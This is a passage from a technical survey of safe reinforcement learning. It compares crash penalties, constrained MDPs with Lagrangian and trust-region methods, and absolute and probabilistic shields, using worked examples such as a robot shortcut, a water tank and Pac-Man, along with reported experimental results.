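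A very large penalty does not solve the problem, because the agent still has to learn from it. With a crash risk of 0.1 per cent and a penalty of 2,000, the shortcut is worth −1 on average, but the return of a single trip has a standard deviation of about 63. After 1,000 trips, the average return still has a standard error of 2, which is as large as the difference between this shortcut and a harmless one worth +1. There is also a 37 per cent chance that the robot has not crashed in those 1,000 trips, in which case it still values the shortcut at +1, because a penalty of any size has no effect before the first crash.

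*ROSARL* (2023) describes the same dilemma, in which too small a penalty may leave the agent unsafe and too large a penalty slows learning. The paper defines the "Minmax penalty" as the mildest penalty for which every optimal policy minimises the probability of reaching an unsafe state, whatever the task rewards are. This penalty depends on the environment's diameter, which is roughly how long the agent needs to get from one state to another, and on its controllability, which is how far the agent's actions determine what happens. The paper's algorithm estimates the penalty while the agent learns its task, so the designer does not have to guess it. However, the agent still has to visit unsafe states, because the estimate comes from experience.

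With enough prior knowledge, a designer can compute a sufficient penalty in advance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) assumes that transitions are deterministic and that every unsafe action leads to a violation within H steps. An agent that reaches an unsafe state stays there and receives −C at every step. An unsafe action can then earn at most the highest reward for H steps, followed by −C forever, while a safe action earns at least the lowest reward forever. Comparing the two sums shows that optimal policies take only safe actions if

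C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a C of 0.11 per step is enough when H is 10, and 1.74 is enough when H is 100. The shortcut violates the assumption because it usually ends without a crash. To cover random crashes, the formula would need a lower bound on p, which the designer doesn't have.

### Tasks that no reward expresses

A Markov reward depends only on the current step (the state, the action and perhaps the next state), not on the history. Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks have no Markov reward that expresses them. One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that use a different action in each state. If both are optimal, each action must be optimal in each state, so the two unacceptable policies, which use the same action everywhere, are optimal too. Another example is a grid in which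 the agent must always move in the same direction.

In LTL, that second task is G north ∨ G south ∨ G east ∨ G west. Whether the agent may go east now depends on the direction it first took. If the state also records that direction, the designer can penalise every change of direction. An automaton stores this kind of information, which is why a later section uses one to define rewards.

Failures of this kind also occur when the acceptable policies are chosen at random. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no matching reward. They also give an algorithm that finds a matching reward in polynomial time whenever one exists, by solving a linear programme, but it requires the transition probabilities. They prove that a task can have a matching reward in each of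 several environments without any single reward that works in all of them.

A Markov reward also cannot represent an absolute ban. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, restate a result by Bowling and colleagues from 2023 that a Markov reward can represent a preference over policies if and only if the preference satisfies the four axioms of expected utility theory and a fifth about discounting. One of the four, continuity, requires that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some lottery between X and Z is exactly as good as Y. Let X be the shortcut without a crash, Y the long way and Z a crash. For someone who accepts no crash risk at all, any lottery with a chance of Z is worse than Y, and a lottery with no chance of Z is better than Y. No lottery is exactly as good as Y, so this preference violates continuity. If the shortcut gains one unit of reward,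 a crash penalty of C deters the agent only from crash risks above 1/C.

Formulas also cannot express some objectives. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating objectives by the rankings of policies they can produce. LTL can express tasks that several reward-based formalisms cannot, and the reverse is also true. A formula is either true or false of a run, so a designer cannot use one to ask directly for as many deliveries as possible. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, discuss the instruction "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". No single reward captures this instruction in every environment, and LTL cannot express it either, because an LTL formula describes what happens in a run, not what could have happened.

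### Constrained MDPs

A cost constraint removes the need to price a crash in units of reward. The standard reference is Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). A constrained MDP adds cost functions c₁, …, cₘ and bounds d₁, …, dₘ to an ordinary MDP, and the problem is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every i

where J_R is the expected total reward of the policy and J_cᵢ its expected total of cost i. Authors differ on how to form the totals. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) adds up costs without discounting over episodes of fixed length, while Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025), in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, give the common version with a discount factor γ and no time limit.

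If the model is known, a linear programme solves the discounted problem. Its variables m(s, a) form the policy's occupancy measure, the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. The programme maximises Σ m(s, a) R(s, a) under three conditions:

- For every state s′, Σₐ m(s′, a) = 1[s′ = s₀] + γ Σ m(s, a) P(s, a)(s′), where 1[s′ = s₀] is 1 for the initial state and 0 otherwise. The agent can be in s′ only because it started there or arrived from somewhere.
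- For every cost, Σ m(s, a) cᵢ(s, a) ≤ dᵢ.
- No m(s, a) is negative.

The policy then takes action a in state s with probability m(s, a)/Σ_b m(s, b). Let x be the probability that the robot takes the shortcut. The reward is x and the expected cost is px. If p is 0.01 and the designer allows a cost of d = 0.001, the best policy has x = d/p = 0.1, so the robot takes the shortcut on one trip in ten.

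No penalty produces this policy reliably. If the penalty C is below 100, the robot always takes the shortcut, above 100 it never does, and at exactly 100 all policies are equally good. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that the objective "maximise one reward while another stays above a threshold" ranks policies in a way that no single Markov reward can reproduce, except in degenerate cases such as a threshold that every policy meets. They add that any single deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal for some reward. But they consider the ranking more important, because a learner in a complex environment rarely reaches the exact optimum, so the reward has to guide it among imperfect policies.

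The linear programme needs p, and it has one variable for every pair of state and action. Most learning algorithms therefore use a Lagrangian method. They combine reward and cost into

J_R(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d)

with a multiplier λ ≥ 0, and alternate between two steps. The agent improves its policy for the current λ, and then the algorithm raises λ if the measured cost is above d and lowers it if the cost is below. The multiplier is a penalty that adjusts itself, and in the example it moves towards 1/p = 100 without anyone knowing p.

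How λ changes during training matters for safety. Suppose λ starts at 0 and changes after each round by 100 times the difference between cost and bound. The robot makes 100 trips per round, always with the best policy for the current λ. While λ is below 100, the robot takes the shortcut every time, its cost is 0.01, and λ rises by 100 × (0.01 − 0.001) = 0.9 per round. λ passes 100 after 112 rounds, when the robot has made 11,200 trips and crashed about 112 times. The robot then switches to the long way, its cost drops to 0, and λ falls by 0.1 per round until it is below 100 again, nine rounds later. One round of shortcuts follows, then nine rounds of the long way, and the cycle repeats. The average crash rate over these ten rounds is 0.001, which meets the bound, but in one round out of ten the rate is ten times the bound. Real implementations change the policy gradually, which smooths out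 the jumps, but they also have to observe excess cost before they raise the multiplier.

Trust-region methods are designed to keep each update close to the bound. The best-known is constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues proposed in 2017. CPO limits how much each update can change the policy and, within that limit, looks for the largest gain in reward that the estimated cost permits. The estimate comes from samples, so an update can still exceed the bound, and a policy that starts out unsafe needs many small updates to become safe.

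### What an expected cost hides

Discounting gives late accidents little weight. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 200 counts for 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13. A policy that is certain to crash at step 200 therefore satisfies a bound of 0.15, which a designer might easily read as "a crash risk of at most 15 per cent". Only a bound of 0 avoids this error. If costs are never negative and their expected discounted total is 0, then with probability 1 the agent never incurs a cost.

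A bound on expected cost does not distinguish between different ways of spreading the same average cost over runs. Two robots can both average one unit of damage per run, even if one scratches a wall every time and the other does no damage in 999 runs out of 1,000 and 1,000 units in the remaining one. If the cost counts violations, a robot that commits ten violations in one run out of 100 has the same expected cost as a robot that commits one violation in each of ten runs out of 100, but the former violates the specification with probability 0.01 and the latter with probability 0.1.

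Choosing another cost function does not help much. Skalse and Abate prove that, for γ ≥ 0.5, if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable runs in the same order, their returns differ only by a positive factor and an added constant. The same holds for costs, so a designer cannot make large total damage count more than proportionally unless the state also records the damage so far.

The discounted sum of costs can also be hard to learn. Manganaris and colleagues trained agents on tasks with forbidden regions and compared two constraints. The first was the usual bound on that sum, with the best of four limits. The second used the lowest safety value the agent would meet at any later time, so the learner only had to predict whether a violation lay ahead. After training, agents completed 4.6 per cent of test runs successfully with the first constraint and 75.4 per cent with the second. Success required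 reaching the goals as well as staying safe, so not every failure was a violation. Manganaris and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of predicting long sums.

### Where constraints and specifications coincide

Some cost constraints are also specifications, so the difference is smaller than these examples suggest. Suppose the cost is 1 when the agent first enters an unsafe state and 0 at all other times, with no discounting. The expected total cost is then the probability that the agent ever enters an unsafe state. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* addresses the problem of maximising discounted reward while keeping this probability at or below a threshold. Taking the product with an automaton extends the problem to every safety property in LTL. For the shortcut, "expected number of crashes at most 0.001" and "G ¬crash with probability at least 0.999" are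 the same requirement. If p is 0.01, both allow the robot to take the shortcut on one trip in ten, and checking either requires information about p.

According to the paper, combining a discounted reward with an undiscounted cost may require the best policy to depend on the history, whereas an MDP without constraints always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state.

Automata can also supply the costs for a learner that has no model of its environment. Manganaris and colleagues use a program to search the automaton for states from which acceptance is impossible and mark every transition into them as a violation. What counts as unsafe can then change during the task. The delivery robot in the earlier example must stay out of the customer's room only until it has the parcel.

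Three differences remain. First, a formula can state order, deadlines and conditions directly, while a cost function needs a state that already records them. Second, the requirement may or may not cover the policies that the agent tries out during training. Third, the method may or may not come with a proof, which depends more on the algorithm than on the form of the requirement. A linear programme on a known model yields a policy that provably meets its cost bounds, and the method of Manganaris and colleagues provably converges, on finite MDPs, to a policy that never violates the safety constraint if such a policy exists. That proof applies only in the limit of training, so it does not cover the policies used before then. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues say Lagrangian methods often work in practice but cannot guarantee safety at any given time, which a shield can do.

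### What constraint methods achieve in practice

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* compares a shield with CPO and with PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to the learning algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation). The six test environments range from a grid with 81 states to a version of Pacman with more than 100,000, and the allowed probability of a violation lies between 0.001 and 0.05. The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training. The paper reports that CPO and PPO-Lagrangian seemed to learn the constraint, but neither obtained a good reward in all environments, possibly because they converge slowly when the limit is strict. The shield had the advantage of receiving the probabilities of all safety-relevant transitions in advance, while the other two methods had to discover the dangers during training.

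The main argument for constraints is that they need no model. For a walking robot or a helicopter in gusty wind, nobody may be able to write one down. Constraint methods need only a cost signal, and they scale to continuous states. Manganaris and colleagues trained a simulated quadcopter and a four-legged robot with eight joints, using 5 million steps of interaction per task. On the three tasks with forbidden regions, the two robots succeeded in 78 to 98 per cent of test runs. A rival method that subtracted 1,000 at every unsafe step reached 15 per cent at best and 0 in most cases, although it did well on tasks without forbidden regions. This result comes from one implementation with one penalty, so it shows only that a large penalty can fail.

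If training takes place in a simulator, crashes during training do no harm and only the final policy matters. The designer can test that policy without examining how it works internally. If it completes 2,995 independent runs without a crash, the designer can be 95 per cent confident that the crash risk is below 0.1 per cent. Manganaris and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to move around in a storage cabinet. It succeeded in all 16 simulated test runs, and they then used the same policy on the real arm. Sixteen successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 17 per cent, but more simulated tests would take little effort. The simulator does have to resemble reality, so this approach still needs an accurate model. In this experiment, the simulator's geometry matched the real cabinet exactly.

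Expected costs are also the natural way to state some requirements. A limit on average energy use or on wear concerns a total, and nobody needs a proof that each run stays below it, so a formula that every run either meets or violates is unsuitable.

The table compares the three approaches on the five parts of a guarantee. It leaves out potential-based shaping, which adds no requirement. A formula alone guarantees nothing, so the last column describes a formula enforced by synthesis or a shield.

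| Part | Penalty in the reward | Bound on expected cost | Specification with synthesis or a shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | A price for each violation | A limit on an average total | A formula that each run meets or violates |
| Model | None for learning, but the right penalty depends on the risk | None for Lagrangian and trust-region methods; all probabilities for the linear programme | Possible transitions for a ban; probabilities, or limits on them, for a bounded risk |
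| Policies covered | At best the optimal one | The linear programme's policy; with learning, at best the policy in the limit | The synthesised policy, or every policy that the shield admits |
| Time covered | Deployment, with less weight on late violations if rewards are discounted | Deployment, with less weight on late violations if costs are discounted | Deployment for a synthesised policy; training as well with a shield |
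| Probability and confidence | No stated limit on the risk | A limit on the probability only if the cost is 1 for the first violation and undiscounted | A stated limit on the probability, with a confidence level if the model comes from data |

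## Shields that rule out every violation

A shield is a finite-state machine that runs alongside the learner and keeps unsafe actions from reaching the environment, starting with the first training step. Unlike a bound on expected cost, it constrains individual actions. A program computes the shield in advance from a safety specification and an abstraction of the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues require two properties of it. A shield is correct if the shielded system never violates the specification, whatever the learner does. It interferes minimally if it forbids an action only when that action could endanger safety. A shield that never lets a car leave its parking space may be correct, but it does not interfere minimally because it also forbids safe driving.

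Roderick Bloem and others proposed shields in 2015 for reactive systems in general, without learning. According to Könighofer and colleagues, Fulton and Platzer independently developed a related method for continuous systems, in which a theorem prover does the verification.

### From the winning region to a list of allowed actions

An observer function gives each state of the environment a label that contains only what matters to safety, such as the water level of the hot-water tank. The specification is an automaton that reads labels and actions. The abstraction is another automaton that reads the same labels and actions, and it enters an error state of its own when an observation contradicts the model. The construction of Alshiekh and colleagues has four steps:

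1. Form all pairs of a specification state and an abstraction state. In each round of the game, the environment picks a label, the system picks an action, and both automata move.
2. Mark a pair as unsafe if the specification automaton is in its error state and the abstraction is not.
3. Solve the safety game to obtain the winning region W.
4. For each pair in W and each label, allow exactly the actions that lead to a pair in W.

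At run time the shield tracks the current pair and looks up the allowed actions, without any planning. At 50 litres with a valve that has been open for a while, the shield allows both *open* and *close*, but at 3 litres it allows only *open*. Its construction doesn't use rewards, so one shield can serve every task in the same environment.

### Before or after the learner

A pre-shield gives the learner a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the learner choose any action and replaces only unsafe choices with safe ones.

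Pre-shielding lets the learner choose freely among safe actions, but the learning algorithm must accept a list of forbidden actions. Könighofer and colleagues note that two common algorithms, PPO and deep Q-learning, have versions that do. Pre-shielding can be hard to add to an algorithm without such a version. A post-shield works with any algorithm, and even with a finished policy that no longer learns. The agent needs no information about the shield.

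A post-shield has to replace each unsafe action the agent picks, and a poor replacement can slow exploration. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore let the agent rank several actions. The shield executes the highest-ranked safe action and chooses one itself only if every ranked action is unsafe.

Replacement also creates a problem of credit. Suppose the tank holds 3 litres, the agent chooses *close*, and the shield keeps the valve open. The heater's energy use in that second gives a reward of −2. The agent can record −2 for *open*, the action that the shield executed, but it also needs a value for *close*. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two options:

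- The agent records a punishment for *close*, say −10. It can then learn that the action is unsafe without ever emptying the tank.
- The agent records the same −2 for *close*. Both actions now look equally good, and the agent has no reason to avoid the unsafe one.

With equal credit, the final policy may well choose *close* at 3 litres. This does no harm while the shield replaces it with *open*, but without the shield the tank could run dry. Punishment makes such choices less likely but does not rule them out, because in some states the agent may never have tried the unsafe action and been punished for it. Under either option, the guarantee therefore holds only if the shield stays on after training.

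### Why the shield is correct, and what it assumes

The proof of correctness rests on four premises:

- The game starts in the winning region.
- In every state of the winning region, whatever label comes next, at least one action leads back into the region.
- Only such actions reach the environment.
- The real system never produces a sequence of labels and actions that the abstraction excludes.

As in any safety game, such actions keep the play in W forever, and at least one is always available. Every pair in W is safe, so the specification automaton can reach its error state only if the abstraction has reached its own error state. The last premise rules that out, so the specification always holds. The argument does not depend on how the learner chooses actions, so the guarantee covers every policy.

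The guarantee depends mostly on the premise that the abstraction allows everything the real tank can do. The synthesis algorithm establishes that the game starts in W and that safe actions exist there, and a programmer can test that the shield blocks what it should, but no computation on the model can confirm the premise about the abstraction. If the tank springs a leak and loses three litres in a second, the game enters the "paradise state", in which the system has already won. The shield then allows every action and no longer protects the tank. A designer can add a fallback, such as an alarm or a fixed safe action.

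The abstraction needs no probabilities, so the premise still requires less than full knowledge of the environment. Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, prove a version of this for agents that see only part of the state. A model that contains every transition of the real system is enough to guarantee that the agent avoids bad states. If the agent must also reach a goal, the model must contain exactly the real transitions, because a transition that exists only in the model might be the only route to the goal. Even the weaker requirement can be hard to meet, because designers seldom know the safety-relevant dynamics in practice, according to Hamel-De le Court and colleagues.

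The argument for minimum interference shows why a more permissive shield could allow violations. Suppose the shield blocks an action a after some history. By construction, a leads out of W, so the environment can then force a violation within finitely many steps, using only labels that the abstraction allows. Alshiekh and colleagues build another MDP in which every label that the abstraction allows at a given point is equally likely. This MDP fits the abstraction and everything observed so far, and in it a violation has a positive probability after a, whatever the learner does next. A shield that is correct for every MDP with this abstraction must therefore block a.

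The shield is thus the least restrictive one for the abstraction, but it may not be for the real environment. If the household never draws a full litre a second for three seconds straight, closing the valve at 3 litres would be harmless, but the shield still forbids it because the abstraction allows that much use. A more precise abstraction would remove the restriction.

### When learning still converges

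A learning algorithm that finds an optimal policy in every ordinary MDP will also find one under a shield, provided that the environment and the shield can be combined into one MDP whose states pair an environment state with a shield state. A pre-shield removes the unsafe actions from each combined state, while a post-shield leaves them available but gives each one the effect of its replacement. The learner converges to the best policy under the shield, which may collect less reward than the best unsafe policy.

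This argument requires the learner to observe the shield's state. If it observes only the water level, choosing *open* at 50 litres sometimes opens the valve and sometimes leaves it closed, depending on how long ago the valve last moved, which the shield's state records. According to Alshiekh and colleagues, the learner can do without the shield's state if the requirement concerns only single states, such as "never touch a wall", and the current observation determines the state of the abstraction.

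The shield must also draw its replacements from a fixed distribution, which may depend on the current state and the agent's ranking but not on time. If early in training the shield replaced an unsafe action with braking, and later with swerving, the action's effects in that state would change while the agent was still estimating them. Pranger and Könighofer suggest, among other options, replacing an unsafe action with the safe action that the learner currently values most. This disturbs the policy less, but the convergence proof does not directly cover it because those values change during training.

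### The original experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on two grids, a driving task, the Atari game Seaquest and the water tank. On the grids, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a given order. It received a reward for a complete tour and a penalty for each violation. It learned with Q-learning, which stores a value for each pair of state and action in a table.

The 9×9 grid had walls and four bombs. The robot was not allowed to hit a wall or to stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. Computing the shield took 2 seconds. Alshiekh and colleagues compared an agent with a post-shield, an unshielded agent, and an unshielded agent with a large penalty for unsafe actions. The first two agents reached the highest reward, but the agent with the large penalty never did. The shield also sped up learning, while the large penalty did not.

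On the 15×9 grid, the learner had to avoid the walls and another robot that circled the centre. This shield took 0.6 seconds to compute. All the agents compared had a post-shield, but some submitted one action and others a ranking of three, and only some recorded a punishment for overruled actions. Only the agent with a ranking of three and no punishment found the shortest path. Punishing overruled actions thus led to a worse route here, although it is meant to help the agent learn.

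Shielded agents learn faster on the grids partly because they make extra updates. When the shield overrides a choice, the agent updates at least two actions in one step, and up to four if it ranks three actions. The abstraction was exact in both grids, so these experiments do not test how a coarse abstraction affects learning.

The driving task used a much coarser model. A car had to circle a block clockwise in an area of 480×480 pixels, moving 3 pixels per step and turning by at most 7.5 degrees. The shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. A right-angle turn takes 12 steps, or 36 pixels of travel, so 60 pixels leaves the car room to turn away. Each shield again took 2 seconds to compute. The agent used a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action. Without a shield, the car improved but was still crashing at the end of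 training. With a post-shield and no punishment, it learned faster and never crashed.

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine and collects divers. The specification required the submarine to surface before its oxygen ran out, and forbade it from surfacing without divers while it had enough oxygen. The agent saw only the screen, while the shield read depth, oxygen and the number of divers directly from the simulator. The shield prevented all violations and left the agent's score about the same.

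For the water tank, shielded and unshielded learners both found the best policy, but the shielded ones took far less time. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones in all their tests, though the environments were small. But a shield can slow learning. Könighofer and colleagues point out that visiting unsafe states can help an agent generalise and understand its task.

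### Specifications with numbers

LTL formulas are built from statements that are true or false, so a designer who wants to compare two numbers must first divide their ranges into finitely many parts. Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, allow comparisons and arithmetic inside the formula. In their running example, the environment picks an integer x at each step and the system answers with an integer y:

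G ( (x < 10 → X (y > 9)) ∧ (x ≥ 10 → y ≤ x) )

The infinitely many values of x fall into three cases, which differ in the options they leave the system. If x is at least 10, the system can make both y > 9 and y ≤ x true. If x is 9, exactly one of them is true for every y. If x is 8 or less, they can't both be true, but the system can make both false. A program finds such cases and replaces the comparisons with true-or-false variables, adding rules about which combinations are possible. The resulting formula is ordinary LTL, and a controller exists for it exactly when one exists for the original. The program then solves this new problem and translates each answer back into a number.

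Suppose the inputs are 15, 15, 7, 5 and 10, and a neural network outputs 6, 5, 13, 16 and 11. The first four outputs satisfy the formula. At the fifth step, y must exceed 9 because the previous x was 5, and must not exceed 10 because x is now 10. The shield replaces 11 with 10, the only legal output.

Rodríguez and colleagues build shields in two ways. The first computes a single controller and accepts the learner's number only if it makes the same comparisons true as the controller's number, so it may correct safe outputs. The second uses the whole winning region and interferes less, but it takes longer to compute and is harder to interpret. For ordinary LTL, the single-controller shield would be pointless because it would leave the learner no choice. With numbers, the learner keeps some freedom because many values can satisfy the same comparisons.

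Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that specifications for real robots also need continuous states and actions, which require other methods.

### Looking ahead during the run

Computing the whole winning region in advance may take too long, and many of its states may never occur. A shield can instead analyze only the states that can follow from the current one. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) describes a shield that does this between decisions. For instance, a robot in a corridor has nothing to decide until the next junction, so the shield can use that time to evaluate the actions available there. Other agents keep moving in the meantime, so the shield has to account for all their possible movements.

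Bounded prescience shielding, a method for Atari games, searches for a safe path of H steps by querying a simulator instead of a written model, as *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains. In the worst case it must try every path of that length, which is more than a million paths with four actions and H = 10.

A short lookahead can also miss a danger until it is too late to prevent it. If the tank's valve closes at 3 litres, the earliest possible violation comes in the third second, so a shield that looks two seconds ahead allows the valve to close. A second later it detects the danger, but the valve must now stay closed. Three seconds of lookahead are enough for this tank because no danger takes longer to develop, but proving that a given lookahead is enough for another system requires the kind of analysis that lookahead is meant to avoid.

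*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* simulates future steps in a learned model of the environment and uses learned estimates of safety for the steps after that. This removes the need for a simulator, but the proof for exact shields does not apply because the learned model only approximates the environment.

### Several agents and hidden states

With several agents, safety depends on what they do together. Suppose two robots stand on either side of a free cell. They are safe unless both enter it. A central shield that sees both choices can allow all three safe combinations. Without communication, each robot needs its own list of allowed actions, and every combination of choices from the two lists must be safe. If one list contains both *enter* and *wait*, the other can contain only *wait*. The second robot then loses an option that would often have been safe.

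Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, compute such lists for agents that see only their surroundings. Each local shield tracks every situation consistent with its agent's observations and allows only actions that are safe in all of them. In their tests, agents on small grids with obstacles chose at random among the allowed actions. The table gives results for a 4×4 grid. "No safe action" means that a shield could not identify any action as safe.

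| Agents | Shield | View | Collision | No safe action | All reached their targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | – | 72.7% | – | 27.3% |
| 2 | cautious | 2 cells | 0% | 0% | 5.1% |
| 2 | permissive | 2 cells | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| 2 | permissive | none | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 | none | – | 96.9% | – | 3.1% |
| 3 | permissive | 1 cell | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |

The cautious shield often makes the agents stay where they are, which prevents collisions but also keeps most agents from reaching their destinations. The permissive shield does much better as long as the agents can see enough. When they can't, it often reaches a state where it can no longer guarantee safety. The zeros in the collision column don't account for what an agent would do after that point.

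Carr and colleagues compute shields for a single agent when part of the state is hidden. Besides preventing violations, these shields keep the agent out of dead ends, from which it could no longer reach its goal. The agent is then proven to reach the goal with probability 1 as long as it keeps trying every allowed action, but the proof gives no limit on how long this takes. In one test that involved evading moving robots, an agent acting at random reached the goal about 1 per cent of the time without a shield and only 8 per cent with one.

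### Tools

Until recently, anyone using a shield had to write a model in a specialist language and connect separate programs by hand. Tempest, which builds on the model checker Storm, is to Pranger and Könighofer's knowledge the only available tool that computes shields for probabilistic environments. Its users previously had to load its output tables into their learning programs themselves. In 2026 Pranger and Könighofer released TempestPy, which connects Tempest to Gymnasium, a standard interface for reinforcement learning, and to Minigrid Safe, a set of grid worlds with slippery tiles and hostile agents. Minigrid Safe generates the formal model of each grid automatically. For any other environment, the user still has to write the model and a function that translates observations into the model's states.

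Tempest calculates the risk of each action in each state, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. If the user sets the permitted risk to 0, only actions that can be part of a completely safe strategy remain. If no action qualifies, the tool allows the least risky ones, and the absolute guarantee no longer holds.

In one demonstration, an agent had to reach a goal while another agent patrolled the grid. The shield treated the patroller as an opponent that might do anything and allowed a risk of 0. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the patroller. The unshielded agent's reward stayed low, and the patroller kept catching it throughout training. Könighofer and colleagues report a smaller difference for a delivery drone that must avoid a second drone. The unshielded drone eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward,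 but the shielded one had no collisions and learned in a fraction of the time.

Tempest lists every state of the model individually, which restricts it to small state spaces. Könighofer and colleagues say that the most advanced shielding methods handle environments with billions of states, but that real applications may need far more.

### Does a shielded agent learn to be safe?

An agent trained with a shield may not learn to avoid accidents on its own. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested this with a two-player version of the game Snake, in which the reward encouraged the agent to cut off its opponent. Some agents trained with a shield, including agents that received −100 for every blocked action, and one trained without. When all of them then played without a shield, the agent that had trained without one did best. The paper suggests that the penalty did not help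 because the shield blocks actions that could lead to a collision later. The agent therefore receives the −100 well before the moment of danger and does not learn which actions cause the collision itself.

Carr and colleagues tried removing the shield during training. Their agents trained for 5,000 episodes in each of six grid environments, with at most one violation per episode. In two of the four settings, the shield was fully active for only the first 1,000 episodes. The researchers then either switched it off at once or applied it with gradually falling probability, so that the agent began to incur penalties for unsafe actions. The table gives the average number of violations across the six environments.

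| Shield | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out | 27 | 5 |

An agent that suddenly loses its shield still relies on protection it no longer has. All its violations must fall in the last 4,000 episodes, so it had an accident in almost half of those episodes. The gradual transition worked far better, and these agents mostly learned to act safely. However, they needed a few accidents to do so, and 5 violations still occurred after training.

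The objection therefore largely holds for agents that lose their shield, but it does not affect the guarantee for agents that keep it. Once computed, a shield needs little processing because it only looks up a list at each step. The main obstacle to keeping it is getting reliable input. The Seaquest shield read the oxygen level from the simulator, but a real submarine would need a reliable sensor. Designers may also want to remove a shield that is more cautious than the task requires, and they can phase it out if a few accidents are tolerable.

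An agent can also train in a simulator without a shield and receive one before deployment. Yang and Yoshida tried this with two agents on a 3×3 grid. Agents that trained without a shield and then received the permissive one were among the best at reaching their targets, as were agents that trained with it from the start. Neither group had any collisions.

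## Shields that allow a limited risk

An absolute shield blocks every action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely the violation is. When chance affects every move, this can leave the agent with almost no allowed actions. If a warehouse robot's brakes fail once in a million stops, every approach to a shelf carries some risk, so an absolute shield keeps the robot away from the shelves. In the yard with the slippery ramp, no absolute shield exists once the stairs are closed, because the only remaining action may end in a crash.

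A designer may accept a small probability of a violation, such as 1 per cent per mission. Ideally, a shield would keep every policy within this limit and leave unchanged every policy that already meets it. Absolute shields do both for a limit of 0. For limits between 0 and 1, the early proposals did neither reliably, and a theorem from 2026 shows that no shield can do both in every MDP.

### Comparing each action with the safest one

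The best-known early proposal measures each action against the safest alternative. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, use a model checker to compute val(s, a), the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can still achieve after taking action a in state s. Let opt(s) be the smallest of these values in s. The shield allows a exactly when

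δ · val(s, a) ≤ opt(s)

where the designer chooses δ between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. With δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, and with δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. The safest action always passes the test, so the agent never runs out of actions, even in a state where every option is bad. But if some action has no risk at all, opt(s) is 0 and the test rejects every action that has any. In such states the shield is as strict as an absolute one, unless the designer replaces the ratio with a difference and allows actions whose risk exceeds the lowest by at most a fixed amount.

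Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on Pac-Man. They used observations from small mazes to learn how the ghosts move, then built a model that leaves out the dots, which matter for the score but not for safety. For a classic maze, this reduces the model from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². They calculated risk only ten steps ahead because the probability of being caught over unlimited time is often 1 whatever the agent does, and because errors in the learned ghost model accumulate with every step. The table gives averages over 300 training games, where a win means collecting all the dots.

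| Maze | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17×6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17×10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27×25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

Three or four ghosts can surround Pac-Man so slowly that a shield that looks ten steps ahead detects the danger too late. Computing the shield for the largest maze took about five and a half hours on one processor core. In a second test, a forklift had to deliver packages without colliding with other forklifts. A shield at the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the share of successful runs from 16 to 71 per cent.

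The shield helped, but it does not bound the total risk. The value val(s, a) is calculated on the assumption that the agent will act as safely as possible after a, but nothing forces it to. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices may still violate the specification with high probability. They also consider the opposite assumption, that the agent will always make the worst choice afterwards. A shield based on this assumption would bound the risk but might be too restrictive or leave the agent with no action at all.

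### How permitted risks add up

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how the test fails. Suppose a robot must make three moves. It can make each of the first two carefully, with no risk, or fast, with a crash risk of 0.1. The third move always has a crash risk of 0.1. The designer allows a total risk of 0.2.

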